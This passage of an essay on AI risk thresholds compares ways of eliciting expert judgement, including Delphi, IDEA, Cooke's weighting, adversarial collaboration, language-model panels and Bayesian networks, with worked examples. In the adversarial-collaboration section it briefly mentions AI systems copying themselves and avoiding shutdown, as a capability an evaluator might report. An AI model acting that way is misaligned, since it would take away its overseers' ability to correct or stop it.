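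No national legislature represents everyone at risk, because a model released in one country can help an attacker in another. People living near a British reactor could at least speak at an inquiry and vote for the Parliament that set up the regulator. An American limit on AI would also determine the risk for people in Kenya or Indonesia, who can't vote in the United States. An international agreement could give their governments a say, but it would probably take longer to negotiate than a national limit. In the meantime, a country could publish its limit and invite comments from abroad.

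## Other ways to collect expert judgement

If a legislature sets the limit on risk, experts still have to estimate the risk, and a Delphi panel is only one way to collect their estimates. In experiments, Delphi has usually done better than the simplest alternatives. Rowe and Wright reviewed these experiments in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999). Delphi groups did better than the pooled answers of people who had worked alone in 12 studies, worse in two and equally well in two. Compared with ordinary meetings, they did better in five, worse in one and equally well in two.

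The comparison with meetings is the weaker one. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a split at least as lopsided as its five to one about 22% of the time, compared with about 1% for the other comparison's twelve to two. The counts also don't show how much more accurate the Delphi groups were. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured methods, and they warned that the typical laboratory Delphi differs in important ways from the original. A regulator therefore has some reason to prefer a Delphi panel to an unstructured meeting, but little reason to assume it is the best structured method.

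### The IDEA protocol

The cybersecurity panels used the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). The facilitator uses the discussion to clarify ambiguous wording and bring out evidence, not to reach agreement. The experts then make their second estimates privately. Each expert normally gives a best guess, a range, and their confidence that the range contains the true value.

Because experts choose their own confidence levels, analysts usually stretch or shrink the ranges to a common level before combining them:

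adjusted lower bound = best guess − (best guess − lowest value) × common confidence ÷ stated confidence

Suppose an expert puts the danger point on the invented test at 50 and is 50% confident that it lies between 40 and 60. At 80% confidence, the lower bound becomes 50 − 10 × 80 ÷ 50 = 34, and the upper bound becomes 66. Without this adjustment, a regulator who wants a cautious threshold would mistake 40 for the low end of what this expert considers likely.

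IDEA addresses several of Delphi's weaknesses. According to *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, its techniques reduce overconfidence and help avoid anchoring and domination by a few members. A holdout also can't delay the result. In *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, which used IDEA to choose emerging issues, scores stayed anonymous in both rounds even though participants discussed them.

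In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (2018), Hemming, Walshe and colleagues tested the method on 14 future outcomes on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as the number of stranded turtles and the air temperature on one island. They randomly divided 76 participants into eight groups and scored the estimates once the monitoring data came in. The groups' pooled estimates were almost always more accurate than individuals' estimates, and both improved after discussion. Murray and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Hanea and colleagues in which discussion also improved accuracy.

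These results support using groups and a second round, but the reef study didn't compare IDEA with a classic Delphi. Several of the study's researchers had also helped develop IDEA. The questions were easier to define than questions about AI danger, and the experts had years of monitoring data to learn from.

Hemming and colleagues also tried to widen recruitment by asking participants to nominate three experts and three people who might have some insight but might not be considered experts. They cite research in which years of experience and peer recommendations didn't predict good judgement under uncertainty. But using IDEA doesn't ensure that different groups agree. In the cybersecurity workshop, the two groups ended about 34 points apart on the hardest exercise.

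### Cooke's method

Averaging experts' answers gives the worst judge as much influence as the best. Roger Cooke's Classical Model instead weights experts by their performance on test questions whose answers the facilitator knows or will soon learn.

For each test question, an expert names three values. The truth should have a 5% chance of falling below the lowest, a 50% chance of falling below the middle one and a 95% chance of falling below the highest. These values divide the scale into four ranges. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert can expect about 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true answers to land in them. The mismatch between the observed and expected counts is:

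mismatch = 2 × sum of [observed count × ln(observed count ÷ expected count)]

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large by chance. An expert could get a good score by giving very wide ranges, so the method also has an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight.

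The table shows three invented experts, with no cut-off.

| Expert | True answers in the four ranges | Calibration score | Information score | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ranges | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.00 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 46% |
| Narrower ranges | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 | 1.5 | 0.93 | 53% |
| Very narrow ranges | 4, 6, 6, 4 | 0.006 | 2.5 | 0.015 | 1% |

The expert with very narrow ranges missed the true answer on eight of the 20 questions, though ranges meant to contain it 90% of the time should miss only two. Suppose the three experts expect 10, 20 and 90 groups, respectively, to attempt an attack next year. The average is 40 with equal weights and 16 with Cooke's weights, and the lower estimate would lead to a laxer capability threshold. Cooke's weights are an improvement only if experts who are overconfident on the test questions are also less reliable about attackers.

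*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes Cooke and Goossens's comparison of methods for weighting experts across 45 studies. Cooke's weights scored higher than equal weights in 44 of them. But the comparison used Cooke's own scoring formula and tested the weights on the same questions used to set them, so it doesn't show how well they would do on new questions.

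Eggstaff and colleagues avoided reusing questions by splitting the test questions in 62 studies in every possible way, calculating the weights from one part and scoring the results on the other. *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments”*, whose authors use Cooke's method, presents the outcome as clear support for it. However, Eggstaff and colleagues used Cooke's combined score, so another measure of accuracy might favour the method less. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites several studies in which equal weights did about as well as other weights or only slightly worse.

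The same comparison also cites Bolger and Rowe's argument that ten test questions are too few to judge an expert's calibration, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 would take 1,546 judgements. For example, an expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 80% of the time still has a 38% chance of getting at least nine out of ten questions right.

Calibration scores are also less reliable when the test questions are related. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, notes that the score assumes independent answers. If one surprise moves many answers in the same direction, a well-calibrated expert can miss most of the questions. In simulations with related questions, a statistical test that should have rejected 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68%. In three social-science studies, Calleo estimates that 18 to 21 test questions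 contained only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Each added question helps less, and if every pair has a correlation of at least 0.25, even an unlimited number is worth no more than about 15 independent questions.

### Test questions for AI danger

According to *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, a good test question for Cooke's method has an answer that nobody on the panel knows yet but that the facilitator will be able to check. The question should also be closely related to what the panel has to judge. In *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices*, researchers who wanted experts to forecast British food prices after Brexit tested them on past price changes. Nobody can test experts on past AI catastrophes in the same way.

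A facilitator could instead ask how the next model will score on a hacking test, what share of novices will complete a laboratory task with its help, or how many attacks of a certain type companies will report next year. To find more such questions, the facilitator could follow McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), who in *Conditional Trees* asked experts to draw up simplified networks of forecasting questions whose answers would be informative about AI risk.

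The choice of questions would partly determine whose judgement counts. Judging by the forecasting studies described earlier, questions about AI test scores would tend to favour experts, while those about laboratory work would favour superforecasters. Developers' employees might also do well simply because they have already seen the next model's results. Many of the answers depend on the pace of AI progress, so one surprise could ruin the scores of otherwise well-calibrated experts, as Calleo describes.

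Even a fair test may not identify the people who are right about catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, short-term accuracy was almost unrelated to estimates of long-term risk, so weighting forecasters by that accuracy would probably have changed the group's estimate little. For AI thresholds, such weighting is better suited to quantities such as attack success rates, where the test questions can closely resemble the real ones.

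### Asking opponents why they disagree

A facilitator can ask experts who disagree to work out why their estimates differ, instead of combining the estimates. Researchers call this an adversarial collaboration. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2024) summarises one that Josh Rosenberg and colleagues ran in April and May 2023. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about AI. Over eight weeks, the participants read, debated online and on video calls, and looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

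The median sceptic's estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants didn't attribute even these changes to the arguments they had heard. Similarly, Karger and colleagues found that four months of discussion in the 2022 tournament, with incentives to share good arguments, didn't materially move either side.

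The participants could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Both sides also thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. But the sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that many species died out after humans arrived. The sceptics' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group.

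One of the best questions they found was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would report by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap. Still, the question shows what evidence each side would accept. Sceptics who doubted theoretical arguments said they would respond to a demonstration, and the concerned group would worry less if years passed without one. A regulator could use this to decide which tests to pay for.

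The experiment also gives reason to doubt quick agreement in a Delphi panel. These participants had many hours to consider each other's reasons and hardly changed their minds. If an AI panel with similarly opposed members converges after reading one page of feedback, conformity is a more likely explanation than persuasion. But Rosenberg and colleagues chose people who strongly disagreed, and a typical panel might include more people open to persuasion. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in such projects on various topics. About 34% reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and the rest gave more complicated answers.

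*Why They Disagree* (2025) analyses arguments about AI risk from a popular podcast and concludes that the disagreements are mainly about causes and predictions rather than morals. However, the podcast guests and the forecasters were mostly discussing what will happen, not how much risk to accept.

### Panels of language models

A Delphi panel takes months, partly because the experts are busy. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, replaced the experts with language models. They instructed a model to play five experts, including a malware specialist, an intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Each simulated expert gave an estimate with reasons. Another instance of the model acted as facilitator and summarised the answers without names. The simulated experts then revised their estimates.

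To test accuracy, Lorenz and Fritz hid one AI system's result on a hacking benchmark and asked the simulated experts to estimate it from the other systems' results. They did this for three benchmarks. With the two most advanced models they used, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between estimates and true results was 0.91 to 0.98, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points when the average of the other results was used as the estimate.

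The simulated experts relied heavily on what they knew about the AI systems. When Lorenz and Fritz withheld the names of the systems and the benchmark, the correlations on two benchmarks became negative. On the third, part of the high correlation arose because the simulated experts recognised that some types of task are harder than others. Within a single type of task, the correlation was 0.71 even with full information.

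These tests show that a language model can fill a gap in a table of benchmark results, but a threshold depends on quantities that no table contains, such as how many criminals would use a model that doesn't exist yet. Lorenz and Fritz acknowledge that nobody can check such estimates directly and that their evidence gives only partial validation. On one benchmark, the simulated experts made their largest error when the system with the hidden score had outscored all the others. They had to extrapolate, as a panel must when it sets a threshold for future models.

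Lorenz and Fritz also compared simulated panels with human ones. On the cybersecurity workshop's questions, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from Group A's by an average of 5 points, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. This agreement doesn't show that Group A was right. When the researchers repeated a study of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea level by 2050 under strong warming, both simulated panels gave medians of about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human experts' 120.

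A simulated panel can also appear to agree more than it should. In another of the comparisons, personas on the same model differed by 2.4 points in the first round and by only 0.5 after feedback, while the same persona on different models still differed by 4.4 points. Five personas on one model are therefore closer to one expert answering five times than to five experts, and they probably share most of their errors. A facilitator could use several models and weight them with Cooke's method. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) found that this weighting helps most when some models are unreliable, and that equal weights are competitive when all the models are strong.

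In SaferAI's larger cybersecurity study, Murray and colleagues compared nine human experts with five personas played by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%. These differences compounded in the risk model, and the humans' estimate of how much AI would increase the total damage was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. If the humans were right, a regulator who used the simulated panel would set a threshold that was much too lax. The simulated experts also sometimes estimated less danger from a model that could solve a harder task, even though the researchers had told them it could solve all the easier ones too.

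A clear advantage of simulated panels is that researchers can find a fault and repeat the exercise. In Lorenz and Fritz's study, both panels gave strangely low figures for ransom payments. The written reasoning showed that most of the simulated experts had multiplied the typical payment, $550,000, by the 30% chance that a victim pays, although the question was only about victims who do pay. After the researchers clarified the wording, the estimates moved close to the human ones, though one model still gave higher figures for the most capable AI. A facilitator could use a simulated panel to find ambiguous questions before human experts answer them.

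### Thresholds from Bayesian networks

A panel's estimate reflects the evidence available when its members answer. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), at the University of California, Berkeley, suggest keeping it current with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which uncertain quantities influence which others. Each quantity has a set of probabilities, and new evidence about one changes the probabilities of the rest. Their paper, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, also criticises companies' thresholds for using undefined words such as "meaningful" and for treating every model below a cut-off as safe.

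Suppose experts think there is a 20% chance that a new model can give criminals expert-level help. They expect attacks to succeed 30% of the time with such help and 10% of the time without it. The estimated success rate is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 14%. The model then passes a hacking test that, according to the experts, 90% of models with this ability would pass, but only 30% of other models. The chance that the model has the ability becomes:

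(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 43%

The estimated success rate rises to about 19%. If the regulator's limit is 17%, the regulator can tell that the model has crossed it without reconvening the panel.

All the inputs to this calculation are still expert guesses. If the experts had thought that 60% of the weaker models would pass the test, the estimated success rate would have risen to only 15%, which is below the limit. The network at least lets analysts change one input at a time to see which guesses affect the result most. They can then spend money on better evidence on those guesses.

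Experts also influence how quickly the network learns. Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's estimate as if it came from past cases, with more cases for a more confident expert. Suppose an expert expects 30% of attacks to succeed and the network counts this as 20 cases, six of them successes. If six of the next ten real attacks succeed, the estimate rises to 12 ÷ 30 = 40%. If the expert is much more confident and the estimate counts as 200 cases, the same ten attacks raise it to only 66 ÷ 210 = 31%. Overconfidence would therefore slow the updating, which is the main reason to use a network.

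Experts would also help decide which quantities to include and where to draw the arrows, and the network can't correct for a route to harm that everyone overlooked. Jackson and colleagues recommend collecting the estimates with methods such as IDEA or Cooke's, so a network would need expert panels of its own. They acknowledge that data on AI-assisted attacks are scarce, that security companies may exaggerate threats in their reports to increase sales, and that the network would become obsolete without regular maintenance. Because there is no record of intolerable AI risks to validate the network against, they propose partial checks, such as testing whether it would have predicted recent attacks from earlier data. They write that how much risk is intolerable remains a question for society rather than statistics.

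*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that a single probability may be the wrong thing to estimate when experts mostly don't know. Its example is a die with a star on one side and possibly on three others. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1 in 6 and could be as high as 4 in 6. An AI panel might similarly report that the evidence supports a risk of at least 5% but doesn't rule out 40%. A regulator with a limit of 10% would then know that the evidence doesn't settle whether the model is safe enough, which an average would hide. The regulator would still have to decide how cautious to be.

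### Reporting standards

Outsiders can judge any of these methods only if the facilitator reports what happened. Two checklists published in 2024 set out what researchers should report. ACCORD covers consensus methods in health research, and DELPHISTAR covers Delphi studies in the health and social sciences. Both checklists include basics such as how researchers chose the panel and defined consensus, which many earlier studies left unclear.

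A checklist can also improve a study before it starts, because a facilitator who knows that readers will ask when the consensus rule was chosen has a reason to choose it before seeing the answers. But a facilitator who turns to the checklist afterwards can't report first-round answers that nobody saved, and full disclosure doesn't correct a biased result. If eight of ten panelists work for AI developers, readers of a complete report can see the imbalance but can't learn what a balanced panel would have said. The checklists also give regulators no guidance on whether a model should be released when the panel fails to agree.

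An error that all the experts share would not show up in the report. When the ten invented experts relied on the same misleading test report, their facilitator could have completed every item on both checklists and still published a threshold 15 points too lax.
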